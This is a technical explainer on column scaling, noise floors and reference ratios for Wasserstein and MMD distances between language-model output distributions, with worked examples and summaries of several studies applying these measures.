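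Subtracting the noise floor from the measured distance corrects only roughly for sampling error. The result is 0 on average when the models are identical. Papp and Sherlock prove that when the models differ, the result is on average no larger than the true distance, and it can be much smaller. With a noise floor of 3 and a true shift of 1, for example, the measured W2 is about 3.16, so subtraction leaves 0.16.

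Subtracting the squares works better here, since 10 − 9 gives exactly 1, but the method is exact only for pure shifts. The result tends to be too high if the new model's outputs are more spread out than the reference's, and too low if they are less spread out. For the model that always outputs the centre of the 20-dimensional Gaussian, with one response per sample, the squared distance averages 20, which is also the true value. The Gaussian's squared noise floor averages 40, so the "corrected" squared distance is −20. Subtracting the average of the two models' own squared noise floors, 40 and 0, gives 0 instead, as if the collapsed model were perfect. Reporting the measured distance and the noise floor side by side is safer, with a significance test used to assess whether the gap between them could be due to chance.

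## Scaling feature columns by a reference

Suppose an analyst records each response's length in tokens and the number of hedges it contains (words such as "perhaps" and "possibly"). Lengths vary by hundreds and hedges by one or two, so the straight-line distance between two responses depends almost entirely on length. The Python library SciPy uses this distance in its multi-dimensional W1 function. The usual remedy is column scaling, dividing each feature column by a measure of its spread before computing any distance. The spread is usually measured in a reference such as a human corpus.

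Researchers also use "normalisation" to mean dividing a computed distance by another distance, as a drift detector in the software package DataEval does. This division only changes the distance's unit, whereas column scaling moves the points and so can change which transport plan is optimal.

### Scaling one column or several

With a single column, scaling only changes the unit of W1, like recording lengths in hundreds of words. If P/s is the distribution of values after division by s, then

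$$W_1(P/s,\, Q/s) = \frac{W_1(P,Q)}{s}$$

Every ground cost shrinks by the same factor, so the optimal transport plan stays the same. Standardisation, the most common form of column scaling, also subtracts the reference mean from each column. This doesn't affect W1, because it shifts both distributions by the same amount. Subtracting each model's own mean would be a mistake, because two models whose responses average 200 and 2,000 tokens could then be at distance 0.

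With several columns the divisors differ, so scaling shortens some moves relative to others. Suppose one model gives a 100-token response with no hedges half the time and a 200-token response with three hedges the other half. Another model gives a 100-token response with three hedges or a 200-token response with none, equally often. One transport plan pairs responses of the same length, so each gains or loses three hedges. Another pairs responses with the same number of hedges, so each gains or loses 100 tokens.

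| Divisors | Cost of pairing by length | Cost of pairing by hedges | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 100 | 3 |
| 200 tokens, 0.5 hedges | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 tokens, 5 hedges | 0.6 | 5 | 0.6 |

The optimal plan pairs by length in the top and bottom rows and by hedges in the middle one. No single factor converts the raw distance of 3 into the scaled distances, so the analyst has to solve the transport problem again for each choice of scale. Column-by-column distances are easier to handle because the analyst can divide each by its own scale afterwards. Here they are all 0, as they were for the two medical models.

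### How the reference can reverse a ranking

Column scaling can also change which of two models looks closer to the reference. Suppose model A's responses match the reference except that each is 100 tokens longer, and model B's match except that each is 20 tokens longer and contains one extra hedge. Within each column, every response shifts by the same amount, so the distance equals the size of the shift. The table shows the average of the two column distances, first unscaled and then scaled by the standard deviations of two different references.

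| Scale | Model A | Model B | Closer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 10.5 | B |
| Reference with deviations of 200 tokens and 0.5 hedges | 0.25 | 1.05 | A |
| Reference with deviations of 20 tokens and 5 hedges | 2.5 | 0.6 | B |

In the middle row, A's extra 100 tokens equal 0.5 standard deviations, which averages to 0.25 over the two columns. B's extra 20 tokens equal 0.1 standard deviations, but its extra hedge equals 2. In the bottom row, A's extra 100 tokens equal 5 standard deviations and B's extra hedge equals 0.2.

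The reversal also occurs with the joint W1, which doesn't average columns. For a pure shift, the joint W1 is the length of the scaled shift. Under the deviations of 200 and 0.5, it is 0.5 for A and 2.0 for B. Under the deviations of 20 and 5, it is 5.0 for A and 1.02 for B.

The scale sets an exchange rate between features. Dividing by 200 tokens and 0.5 hedges makes one hedge worth 400 tokens, while dividing by 20 tokens and 5 hedges makes it worth 4. Without scaling, the rate defaults to one token per hedge. The column averages of A and B tie when a hedge is worth 80 tokens, so a reference favours A if it sets the rate above 80 and B if it sets the rate below 80.

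Neither reference has to be wrong. A collection of encyclopaedia articles might vary greatly in length but rarely hedge, while short replies from a medical helpline might be similar in length but vary greatly in how much they hedge. A scaled distance measures the size of a change relative to the variation in the reference, not how much the change matters to a reader, who may not care about an extra hedge in either setting. A paper that reports scaled distances should therefore name the reference and give the divisors, so that readers can work out how much a change in one feature counts relative to a change in another.

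### Choosing a measure of spread

The standard deviation is the most common divisor. *Which test is the best?* (2022), a guide from the monitoring software company Evidently AI, recommends it for comparing features with different units, such as grams and years. The scaled W1 is then the average number of standard deviations that each value has to move. Evidently AI's *Data drift parameters* lists this version as the default for numerical columns with more than 1,000 rows.

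The other common divisors are:

- the interquartile range, which is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles;
- the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their own median;
- the min–max range, which is the largest value minus the smallest.

For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the interquartile range is 1.35σ and the MAD is 0.67σ. Dividing by the interquartile range instead of the standard deviation therefore lowers every score by 26% on such data. To avoid this kind of change in scale, Zhang, Thoyas and colleagues (2026), in *Set the Night on FIRE*, multiply W1 by 0.674 before dividing by the MAD, so that on a bell curve the result equals W1 divided by the standard deviation.

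The divisors differ most when the reference has outliers. Suppose a reference has 1,000 responses whose lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 tokens, and a new model's responses are all 100 tokens longer. Now suppose 10 of the reference responses are instead 10,000 tokens longer than average, while the shift stays at 100 tokens.

| Divisor | Score without outliers | Score with 1% outliers |
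|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Interquartile range | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| MAD, with the factor of 0.674 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Min–max range | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Ten faulty responses cut the score by a factor of ten when columns are scaled by the standard deviation, and by even more when they are scaled by the range. The range also grows with the size of the reference. For normally distributed data, it averages about 5.0σ with 100 values and 7.7σ with 10,000, so collecting more reference data makes every model look closer. A range fixed in advance, such as the width of a ten-point survey scale, avoids this problem.

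Sibilla, Voukelatou and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Generative Models Enable Subnational Refinement of Sparse Humanitarian Surveys*, trained a generative model on small subsamples of eight household surveys from six countries, then measured how closely its synthetic households matched the full survey in each region. They divided each variable by its interquartile range because household spending and food consumption have heavy tails, meaning that a few households have extremely large values. They calculated this range from the full survey, so the divisor is the same across regions and competing methods.

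They also report errors in regional averages, but in standard deviations, and they warn that the two measures are not on a common scale. The warning matters because W1 is never smaller than the difference between the means when both have the same unit. If a bell-shaped variable shifts by one standard deviation, the error in the mean is 1 and W1 in interquartile ranges is 0.74, which seems to break that rule. In the example with runaway responses, the two numbers would be 0.10 and 0.73. In both cases, subtracting one from the other would not show how much of the error lies in the shape of the distribution.

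Robust divisors such as the MAD are little affected by outliers because they don't measure the tails, which sometimes matter most. If the runaway responses are a real feature of the reference, a shift of 100 tokens is arguably small relative to its spread. The choice of divisor depends on whether the extreme values are errors or real behaviour.

Cut-offs for scaled scores are conventions. Evidently's guide treats a score of 0.1 as drift, while Zhang and colleagues call anything up to 0.05 small and values from 0.05 to 0.2 small to moderate. A fixed cut-off can also correspond to different relative changes, depending on the column's standard deviation. In a column with an average of 500 tokens, a 5% rise is 25 tokens. If the standard deviation is 100, the score is 0.25, which is above Evidently's cut-off. If it is 500, the score is 0.05, which is below it.

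Scaling does not remove sampling error either. For two samples of 1,000 values from the same bell curve, the noise floor is about 0.06 standard deviations. It rises above 0.1 when each sample has fewer than about 330 values, so two samples from the same model would on average exceed Evidently's threshold.

#### Whitening

Dividing each column separately takes no account of correlations. Word count and character count rise and fall together, so a table that contains both counts length twice. Whitening corrects for this by using the full covariance matrix Σ of the reference. It multiplies each row of features by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, after which the reference has a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlation between columns. The straight-line distance between two whitened points is the Mahalanobis distance:

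$$d(x,y) = \sqrt{(x-y)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-y)}$$

Suppose word count and character count have a correlation of 0.98 in the reference. The table compares two shifts, measured in standard deviations of each column.

| Change in the model's responses | After column scaling | After whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Longer responses: both counts up by 1 | 1.41 | 1.01 |
| Shorter words: word count up by 0.1, character count down by 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.00 |

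Column scaling makes the change in length ten times as large as the change in word choice. Whitening makes the two changes equal, because a response with that many words for its length is about as unusual in the reference as one that is a standard deviation longer.

Whitening can detect unusual combinations of individually ordinary values. But it also magnifies the directions in which the reference varies least, and a measurement error or a small bias in the feature counter can produce a large distance there. Those directions are also hard to estimate. The covariance matrix of 67 features has 2,278 distinct entries, which a few thousand texts can estimate reasonably well. For an embedding with 4,096 dimensions, a covariance matrix estimated from 1,000 responses has no inverse, so whitening requires another step, such as keeping only the directions with the most variance.

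Whitening also makes the result independent of how the analyst defined the columns. Replacing word count and character count with their sum and difference would change column-scaled distances but not whitened ones. Zhang and colleagues encountered a similar dependence on coordinates in astrophysics. They compared the velocities of stars and dark matter that simulated galaxies had absorbed from smaller ones. For one recent merger, the distance was small for each component of velocity, but the sliced distance over all three dimensions was much higher. For the three-dimensional comparison, they divided by a single number, the MAD of the speeds. This works because all three components are in kilometres per second, and a common divisor does not change the optimal transport plan.

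Embeddings have no natural columns, so scaling them one by one is hard to justify. One of the methods in Evidently AI's *Embeddings drift parameters* tests every component as a separate column, by default with the Wasserstein distance, and reports the share that have drifted. Suppose an embedding has 1,024 components, all uncorrelated and with a standard deviation of 1, and a new model shifts one of them by 4. With a threshold of 0.1, one component in 1,024 counts as drifted. Rotating the space can spread the same shift evenly, so that every component moves by 4/32, or 0.125, and all 1,024 count as drifted. The rotation changes none of the distances between responses, so the share of drifted components depends on an arbitrary feature of the encoder.

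### Rare and constant columns

For a behaviour that a response either shows or doesn't, coded as 1 or 0, W1 is the difference between the two rates. If the reference rate is p, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which becomes small as p approaches 0. The same rise of one percentage point then gets very different scores:

| Rate in the reference | Rate in the new model | W1 in reference standard deviations |
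|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 11% | 0.03 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.32 |
| 0% | 1% | undefined |

Scaling by standard deviation gives rare behaviours more weight, regardless of how much they matter. There is a good case for the extra weight when the behaviour is serious. A rise from 0.1% to 1.1% in giving instructions for a weapon is an elevenfold increase, and it matters far more than a rise from 50% to 51% in the use of bullet points. But the same elevenfold rise in the use of semicolons also counts as 0.32 standard deviations.

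A few columns for rare behaviours can also dominate an average. If a behaviour goes from 0.1% of responses to all of them, it scores 31.6, while one that goes from 50% to all of them scores 1. In an average over 67 columns, the rare behaviour alone adds 0.47, as much as if every column had shifted by nearly half a standard deviation.

The scores of rare columns are also unstable. If a feature's true rate is 0.1%, a reference of 1,000 responses will contain it once on average. There is a 37% chance that it never appears, which leaves the score undefined. There is also a 37% chance that it appears exactly once, in which case a rise of one percentage point scores 0.32. If it appears twice, the same rise scores 0.22. The score therefore depends on which responses happened to be drawn for the reference, and collecting more responses from the new model doesn't help.

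Robust divisors are zero more often than the standard deviation. The MAD is zero whenever more than half of the values are identical, and the interquartile range is zero whenever the 25th and 75th percentiles are equal. If 80% of reference texts contain no hedge, both are zero, but the standard deviation is not. An analyst who switches to the MAD to handle extreme text lengths can therefore lose every feature that is absent from most texts.

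#### What software does about zero spread

The value a program returns when the divisor is zero can hide a real change. In tab-right, a Python package for comparing tables, *Source code for tab_right.drift.univariate* includes a function that divides W1 by the range, standard deviation or interquartile range of the combined samples. If that divisor is zero, the function returns a score of 0.0.

This is harmless for the range and the standard deviation, because they are zero only if every value in both samples is the same, and then W1 is zero too. With the interquartile range it can be badly wrong. Suppose the column is the number of lines of code in a response. In the reference, 5% of responses contain code, averaging 100 lines, and in the new version 35% do, with the same distribution of lengths, so W1 is 30 lines. If the samples are equally large, 80% of the combined values are zero, so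 the interquartile range is zero and the score is 0.0, the same as for identical samples.

The default divisor in tab-right is the range, so this happens only to users who choose the interquartile range. The output also includes the unscaled distance, where a careful user would notice the 30. The package's calculator avoids some of these cases by treating a numeric column as categorical if either sample has 20 or fewer distinct values. It then uses Cramér's V, which measures association between categories on a scale from 0 to 1. A yes-or-no column therefore isn't scaled by the divisor unless the user overrides the automatic choice or calls the underlying function directly.

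Evidently AI also uses other tests for columns with few distinct values. For example, with up to 1,000 reference rows, it uses a chi-squared test, which compares counts, for numeric columns with five or fewer distinct values. A column that is completely empty in either sample raises an error. If only some values are missing, the software drops them, and its documentation recommends a separate test for the share of missing values. That test matters for features that some responses don't have, because if a new model leaves half of its responses blank, the average sentence length of the rest may not change.

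Analysts who write their own code often divide by the larger of the spread and some small floor. This avoids division by zero, but when the spread is below the floor, the score depends on the floor chosen. For a behaviour absent from the reference, a rise to 1% scores 10 with a floor of 0.001 and 0.1 with a floor of 0.1.

It is better to leave constant columns out of the scaled average and report them separately as rates, for example "0 of 1,000 reference responses and 10 of 1,000 new ones". If a scaled value is essential, the number of reference responses sets a lower bound on it. When a behaviour occurs in none of 1,000 independent responses, its true rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, so its standard deviation is below 0.055. If the true new rate is 1%, the difference is at least 0.7 percentage points and the scaled distance is at least 0.13.

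### Fixed and pooled scales

A fixed scale comes from one reference and stays the same for every comparison, while a pooled scale comes from the two samples in each comparison combined. Pooling needs no separate reference and treats both samples alike, but the divisor grows with the difference that the analyst wants to measure.

If two equally large samples come from distributions that each have a standard deviation of 1 and differ by a shift of δ, the pooled standard deviation is $\sqrt{1+\delta^2/4}$.

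| Shift | Score on a fixed scale | Score on a pooled scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.96 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.00 |

For small shifts, it makes almost no difference whether we divide by the reference's spread or the pooled spread. Zhang and colleagues, who divide by the spread of the stars alone, checked the pooled version and found only marginally smaller values. For large shifts, the pooled score approaches a limit of 2, so a model ten times as far from the reference as another can get almost the same score.

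The limit depends on the relative sizes of the samples. If one sample makes up 90% of the pool, the score can reach 3.33. Two teams that compare the same pair of models will publish different scores if only one team uses balanced samples, even if sampling error is negligible.

Pooled scaling thus gives up one of the main attractions of W1, which is that it grows in proportion to a shift in the mean. NannyML's *Choosing Univariate Drift Detection Methods*, a guide to monitoring software, showed this proportional growth by shifting the mean of a sample of 1,000 values in steps, with 500 trials at each. The Jensen–Shannon distance was relatively more sensitive to small shifts than to large ones, and dividing W1 by a pooled spread makes it behave more like that. The score in Superwise's *Drift metrics* goes further and caps the distance at 100. Every pair of distributions without overlap scores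 100, however far apart they are. Such a cap may be acceptable for an alarm, but the score can't show which of two alarms at the cap is worse.

Scaling by the average of the two samples' standard deviations, as the Python library ADAPT does before computing a Fréchet distance, solves part of the problem. A shift changes neither standard deviation, so the score keeps growing with the shift. But the score still levels off as the difference in spread grows. If two bell curves have the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 10, W1 divided by the average standard deviation is 1.31. Increasing the larger standard deviation to 100 raises the score only to 1.56.

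#### The triangle inequality

Pooled scores are also not distances in the mathematical sense, because each pair of models has its own unit. For example, on a single feature, model P might always give 0, model Q might always give 0.01, and model R might give 0 in 99% of responses and 100 in the other 1%.

| Pair | W1 | Pooled standard deviation | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.01 | 0.005 | 2.00 |
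| P and R | 1.00 | 7.05 | 0.14 |
| R and Q | 1.01 | 7.05 | 0.14 |

The pooled score violates the triangle inequality, because the score between P and Q is 2, while the scores between P and R and between R and Q add up to about 0.28. It also reverses the ranking. Q is a hundred times closer to P than R is in the original units, but fourteen times further away by pooled score. This happens because R's rare extreme values increase the pooled spread by more than they add to W1.

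This rules out many uses of a table of pooled scores, such as drawing a map of models or grouping them into families, because these assume that all the distances have the same unit. Two models with small scores against the same human corpus could have a large score against each other, which cannot happen with a true distance.

With a fixed scale, all three distances have the same divisor, so the triangle inequality holds. One compromise is to compute a single scale from all the models in a study pooled together and use it for every pair. The distances within the study are then consistent, but adding another model changes the scale and therefore every published score.

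A fixed scale goes out of date, but taking a new scale from each previous release changes the unit every time. Suppose response lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens in version 1 and 50 in version 2. A rise of 10 tokens then scores 0.1 when version 2 replaces version 1, and 0.2 when version 3 replaces version 2. Keeping the version 1 scale makes the two changes comparable, although after many releases it may reflect variation that no current model shows. Reporting the unscaled column distances as well lets readers convert between scales.

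### Human-likeness in five registers

*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed human scale to compare seven open models with human writers. It treats human-likeness as a matter of register, the variety of language that suits a situation. For example, casual conversation and research papers differ in how often they use contractions, so a model can be close to human usage in one and far from it in the other.

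Nieth and colleagues represented each text by 67 grammatical and lexical features that the linguist Douglas Biber published in 1988, such as past-tense verbs, contractions and hedges. The models wrote texts from descriptions of real ones. For a news article, the prompt was a one-sentence summary, and for a conversation it was information about the speakers, the setting and the topics. The basic prompts contained none of the original text, so the models had to infer the appropriate style. Nieth and colleagues cut all texts to between 400 and 440 tokens, used 600 texts per sample and took the human-written texts from before the release of ChatGPT.

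#### The scale and the choice of MMD

For each register, they subtracted each column's mean in the full human corpus and divided by its standard deviation in that corpus. They then computed the squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel, setting its width to the median distance between human texts in that register. Because the column scales and kernel width are fixed within a register, all distances in it are comparable, including those between two models. Distances from different registers are not directly comparable, because each register has its own standard deviations and kernel width.

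Nieth and colleagues give two main reasons for choosing MMD. First, it needs only a kernel with one width parameter, whereas measures related to the Kullback–Leibler divergence require an estimate of the probability density, which is hard to obtain in 67 dimensions. Second, with a suitable kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it covers combinations of features as well as single ones. These are good reasons to prefer MMD to the Kullback–Leibler divergence or to an average over columns, but they don't rule out a joint W1, which also needs no density estimate and is zero only for identical distributions.

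Another argument for MMD, which Nieth and colleagues do not make, is that it limits the effect of rare features. With 67 uncorrelated standardised columns, two human texts are typically about 11.6 apart. If a construction appears in one human text in a thousand, a text that contains it is about 32 standard deviations from the others in that column and about 34 overall. A joint W1 includes this whole distance whenever the transport plan moves such a text to an ordinary one. A Gaussian kernel with a width of 11.6 gives typical pairs a similarity of 0.61 and pairs that differ in this construction a similarity of 0.01. The similarity can't fall below zero, so one text with a rare construction has a limited effect on the total.

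They still used the earth mover's distance for two supporting tasks. To pick 600 human texts that represent a whole corpus, they drew 1,000 random subsets and kept the one with the smallest total of one-dimensional distances from the full corpus. The dimensions for this task were six weighted combinations of features that Biber had identified. MMD would have been slow here because its running time grows with the square of the number of texts.

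One set of plots shows W1 between each model's texts and the human texts for each of the 67 standardised columns. A second set shows the difference between the means. Where W1 is much larger than the difference in means, the two distributions differ in spread or shape.

#### Findings

Every model was further from the human texts in every register than two human samples typically are from each other. The closest model depended on the register:

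| Register | Human texts | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Transcripts of British speech | Qwen 3 |
| Academic writing | Introductions to computational linguistics papers | Apertus 70B |
| Instructions | wikiHow articles | Apertus 70B |
| Fiction | Stories by Reddit users | Qwen 3 |
| News | BBC articles | Qwen 3 |

Size did not determine the ranking. The two Qwen models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, often came closer to human usage than models with 70 billion. Models from the same family tended to be close together, and the Gemma models were far from all the others.

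Adding one to three human examples to the prompt usually made a minor difference, though it brought Llama 3.1 8B much closer to human text in fiction and news. No model reached the human range, even with three examples. For conversation, Nieth and colleagues tried several versions of the prompt with different wording, order and tone. The distances changed but the ranking of the models did not, and the correlations between versions were at least 0.985. They didn't repeat this check for the other registers.

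In all five registers, every model used longer words than people did. With a few exceptions in fiction, the models also used more nominalisations (nouns formed from verbs, such as "negotiation"), more adjectives before nouns and more present-participle clauses, but fewer past-tense verbs. Other differences appeared in only one register. In conversation, for example, all the models used more "pied piping", as in "the person to whom I spoke".

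Pied piping is probably very rare in transcribed speech, so its human standard deviation is small and a modest increase produces a high scaled score. The plots of W1 by column therefore show which features are unusual by human standards, but a feature at the top of the list may occur in only a few of a model's texts. The unscaled means, which the study also reports, are needed to tell how often a feature occurs.

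Rare features may also affect a result about variety. Nieth and colleagues added up the variances of the 67 standardised columns, a total that is about 67 for human texts by construction. The models generally had lower totals in four registers, which suggests that their texts are more alike than human ones. In conversation they had higher totals. But if a feature appears in 0.1% of human texts and 1.1% of a model's, its variance is 10.9 times the human one, so it adds 10.9 to the total instead of 1. A handful of such features could raise the total even if the model varied less than people on most other features. The median of the 67 variances would be a useful check.

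Column scaling also gives more weight to kinds of difference that are spread over many columns. Biber's dimension for how personally involved a text is, as opposed to informational, uses 28 of the features, including contractions, questions and first-person pronouns, while another of his dimensions, mostly passives and related constructions, uses only six. A model that writes stiff dialogue differs from human speakers in many columns at once, and column scaling counts each of them. In conversation, every model was less involved than the human speakers, and the distances were much larger relative to the human baseline than for wikiHow articles. Whitening would show how much of that gap comes from counting related features repeatedly.

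The study's separate classifier is good evidence that the differences are real and don't come from the choice of distance. A logistic regression on the same 67 features distinguished human texts from model texts with 92% to 99% accuracy, depending on the register. A single classifier for all five registers reached 88%, which supports the decision to treat registers separately. However, the seven models date from 2024 and 2025, and the ranking may differ for current models.

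Nieth and colleagues published the human samples, the mean and standard deviation of every column, and the kernel widths, so that other researchers can score a new model without recomputing the old results. The new scores are comparable with the old ones only if the researcher also uses the same prompts, text length and feature counter. If the scales were pooled from each pair instead, the scores would not be comparable, because the unit would change with every new model.

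## Dividing distances by a reference distance

Researchers who compare several models often put the distances in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each task, behaviour or target distribution. The columns may have different units, such as words, toxicity points and steps on a survey scale, so many papers divide the distances in each column by a reference distance that serves as the column's unit. The result is a reference ratio. Unlike column scaling, this division doesn't change the transport plan.

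Suppose a fine-tuned model's answers to a five-point survey question are 0.6 steps from the human answers. The scale is 4 steps wide, two samples from the same model are 0.1 steps apart on average, the model was 0.8 steps from the human answers before fine-tuning, and a rival model is 0.5 steps away. The distance of 0.6 can become any of four ratios:

| Unit | Ratio | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of values above 1 |
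|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible distance | 0.15 | The distributions are identical | They sit at opposite ends of the scale | Impossible |
| Noise floor | 6 | The samples are identical | The samples differ as much as two from one model usually do | They differ by more than that |
| Starting model's distance to the target | 0.75 | The model has reached the target | It is as far away as when it started | It has moved away |
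| Another model's distance to the target | 1.2 | The model matches the target | It is as far away as the other model | It is further away than the other model |

A reader who sees only the 0.15 may think the model is close to the human answers, and one who sees only the 6 may think it is far off.

### The largest possible distance

Survey studies usually divide the distance by the width of the answer scale. Santurkar and colleagues did this for each question, subtracted the result from 1 and averaged over questions to get an alignment score, where 1 is a perfect match. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* reports the distance itself, divided by 9, the width of a ten-point scale. Three models answered a question about the importance of God in the role of people from 63 demographic groups. For American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, the Polish model Bielik-11B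 answered 5 about 90% of the time, while 37% of the real respondents chose 10. The distance was about 3.3 steps on the scale, or 0.365 after dividing by 9.

The width of the scale is a known constant, so any sampling error in the ratio comes from the distance. In the same study, 95% intervals for the ratio were about 0.30 wide for groups with around 10 human respondents and less than 0.05 wide for groups with more than 300.

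*ChronoCulture* divides distances by the width to put questions with different numbers of options on a common scale from 0 to 1. However, a step then counts for less on a longer scale. *ChronoCulture* calls a country's attitudes stable if the distance between two survey years, divided by the width, is at most 0.03. That threshold equals 0.12 steps on a five-point scale and 0.27 steps on a ten-point scale.

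Columns with a common maximum can still differ in difficulty, because the largest distance a model can reach depends on the target. If everyone in a population answers 1 on a ten-point scale, the largest possible distance is 1, which a model reaches by always answering 10. If the population spreads its answers evenly over all ten points, the largest possible distance is 0.5, which a model reaches by always answering 1. A model that spreads its own answers evenly, using no information about either population, gets a distance of 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second.

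*Speak vs. Know* seems to have found a real case of this. It asked OLMo-3.1-32B to state how people would answer World Values Survey questions, without naming a country, and ranked 66 countries and regions by how well their real answers matched. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian answers are nearly uniform, and the distributions that models state also tend to be flat, which may explain the match. The study doesn't rule out that the model's opinions really are close to Mongolian ones, and the score alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

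Scoring a uniform guess in every column is an easy check. In *ChronoCulture*, a uniform guess was within 0.10 of the real answers in both survey years for 8% to 11% of the stable cases. The six language models' answers were that close for 54% to 80% of them, so flat guessing can't explain the models' accuracy.

### The noise floor

Dividing the distance between two models by the noise floor shows how large it is relative to the distance between two samples from one model. Similarly, the drift detector in DataEval takes W1 between the training data and the new data for each feature and divides it by W1 between the training data and a validation set from the same source. By default, it reports drift if the ratio exceeds 1.4 for any feature.

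This ratio measures how easy a difference is to detect, which depends on the sample size as well as on the models. For a bell curve, the noise floor is about 0.06 standard deviations with 1,000 values in each sample and about 0.03 with 4,000. A real shift of 0.3 standard deviations therefore has a ratio of about 5 with the smaller samples and 10 with the larger ones, and with enough data even a trivial difference can have a large ratio.

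The samples in the numerator and denominator also need to be the same size. An example in DataEval's documentation has 200 training points, 100 validation points and 50 new ones. The noise floor of a single feature is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{1/n + 1/m}$ for samples of size n and m. Even without drift, the average distance to the 50 new points would therefore be 1.29 times the average distance to the 100 validation points, which is most of the way from 1 to 1.4. The detector is right to declare drift in this example because the new points are all zeros.

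#### A climate emulator's "noise"

In climate modelling, the "noise" in the denominator can instead be natural variability. Bouabid, Souza and Ferrari (2025), in *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs*, trained a generative model to imitate the monthly output of much slower climate simulations. For each grid cell, variable and season, they computed W1 between the emulator's values and the simulation's, then divided it by the standard deviation of the simulation's natural variability. They called the result an "EMD-to-noise ratio".

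The denominator is the standard deviation of one distribution, not the distance between two samples from it, so the division is a form of column scaling. A ratio of 1 means that probability mass moves one standard deviation on average, which is far more than sampling error would normally produce.

Bouabid and colleagues treat ratios below 0.5 as a sign that the emulator reproduces the simulation within its natural variability. They propose this as a practical rule after comparing pairs of curves with different ratios by eye. An emulator with a steady error can still pass. If a region's monthly temperatures have a standard deviation of 2 °C, an emulator that is 0.9 °C too warm every month scores 0.45 and passes. This bias would be hard to notice in any single month, but it might matter a great deal to someone estimating crop yields over decades.

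Most regions had low ratios. For rainfall, the highest ratios were in places with strong contrasts between dry and wet months, where the emulator reproduced the change of season poorly. High ratios for wind speed and humidity in the central United States came from overfitting to historical simulations, and disappeared when the researchers removed most of those simulations from the training data. Mapping the ratios helped identify such failures.

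Where natural variability is very small, the ratio can be large even though the error is small. Bouabid and colleagues therefore replaced any standard deviation below 0.1 with 0.1 in their maps. A distance of 0.05 in a cell with a standard deviation of 0.02 then gives a ratio of 0.5 instead of 2.5.

### The starting model's distance to the target

When researchers modify a model to bring it closer to a target, a natural unit is the distance it had to cover. Wu and Lim (2026), in *DecisionUnlearn-Bench*, apply this to machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of some training data without training the model again from scratch. Their target is an "oracle", a model trained in the same way but without the deleted data. If $D_0$ is the original model's distance from the oracle and D is the distance after unlearning, the progress score is

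$$P = 1 - \frac{D}{D_0}$$

Subtracting the ratio from 1 makes higher scores better. A score of 1 means the model matches the oracle, 0 means it is no closer than before, and a negative score means it has moved farther away. The score can't exceed 1, but it has no lower limit.

Wu and Lim use the Jensen–Shannon divergence rather than the earth mover's distance (W1). Their models sort customer requests into categories, such as types of banking enquiry, that have no order on which to base a ground cost. The ratio is calculated the same way with W1.

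Reported progress depends on whether a paper divides distances or squared distances. If an intervention halves W2, progress is 50% when calculated with W2 and 75% with squared W2. The same applies to MMD and its square. Two papers can therefore correctly report different progress for the same change.

#### When the denominator shrinks

Wu and Lim warn against reading progress as a stable effect size when $D_0$ is negligible, and they report $D_0$ and the absolute gain next to every progress score. One of their experiments shows why. They deleted all training examples of four types of banking enquiry, applied an unlearning method called SimNPO to a small Qwen model, and then offered the same models different sets of answer options.

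| Options offered | Starting distance $D_0$ | Progress | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 0.608 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 12, including close neighbours of the deleted types | 0.438 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 12, including random other types | 0.148 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

With random alternatives, the unlearned model has the lowest progress score but is also closest to the oracle. The labels are meaningful phrases, so even a model that never saw an example of a deleted type can often choose the right label when the alternatives are unrelated. The oracle did so for 80% of the deleted training examples, compared with 27% when it chose from all 77 options. The original model and the oracle therefore gave similar answers before any unlearning, which made the starting distance small.

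The opposite happened on a second dataset when Wu and Lim replaced the meaningful labels with arbitrary codes and retrained the models. For one group of eight categories, $D_0$ rose from 0.298 to 0.983. Progress improved from 0.22 to 0.28, but the distance left grew from 0.23 to 0.71. Both measures are valid because progress is the share of the gap that the method closed, while the distance left is how different its answers still are from the oracle's.

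A small $D_0$ also magnifies measurement errors. For the same eight categories with meaningful labels, $D_0$ was 0.298 with all the options and 0.039 with a small random set. An error of 0.02 in the final distance changes progress by 0.07 with the larger $D_0$ and by 0.51 with the smaller one.

The denominator can consist largely of noise. When Wu and Lim deleted a random 5% of the training examples instead of whole categories, the median $D_0$ over 20 models was only 0.035. In the one model they checked, $D_0$ was no more than about twice the distance between models trained on identical data. They did not compare unlearning methods on this task.

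Averaging progress scores across categories can also mislead when some starting distances are small. Suppose one category starts 0.50 from the oracle and ends 0.10 away, and another starts 0.01 away and ends 0.05 away. Their progress scores are 0.8 and −4, which average to −1.6. Averaging the distances before dividing gives 0.71. Wu and Lim average before dividing and leave out the mean of the per-category scores because some of the denominators are small. Averaging first gives the most weight to the categories where deletion made the most difference, which seems right if the question is how much of the total effect the method reproduced.

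Progress depends on the model's whole distribution of answers, so it can detect a failure that a simpler measure misses. In one test, SimNPO removed 78% as much probability from the deleted categories as the oracle's retraining did, and RMU removed 72% as much. But SimNPO's progress score was 0.56 and RMU's was only 0.04, because RMU had not moved the answers as a whole much closer to the oracle's.

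#### Dividing by the size of a real change

*ChronoCulture* uses a related ratio to test whether models reproduce changes in attitudes over time. It divides the distance between a model's predictions for two years by the distance between the real survey answers in those years. Here the ideal value is 1, and 0 means the model predicts no change. For all six models, the median ratio was below 1 and fell as the real change grew.

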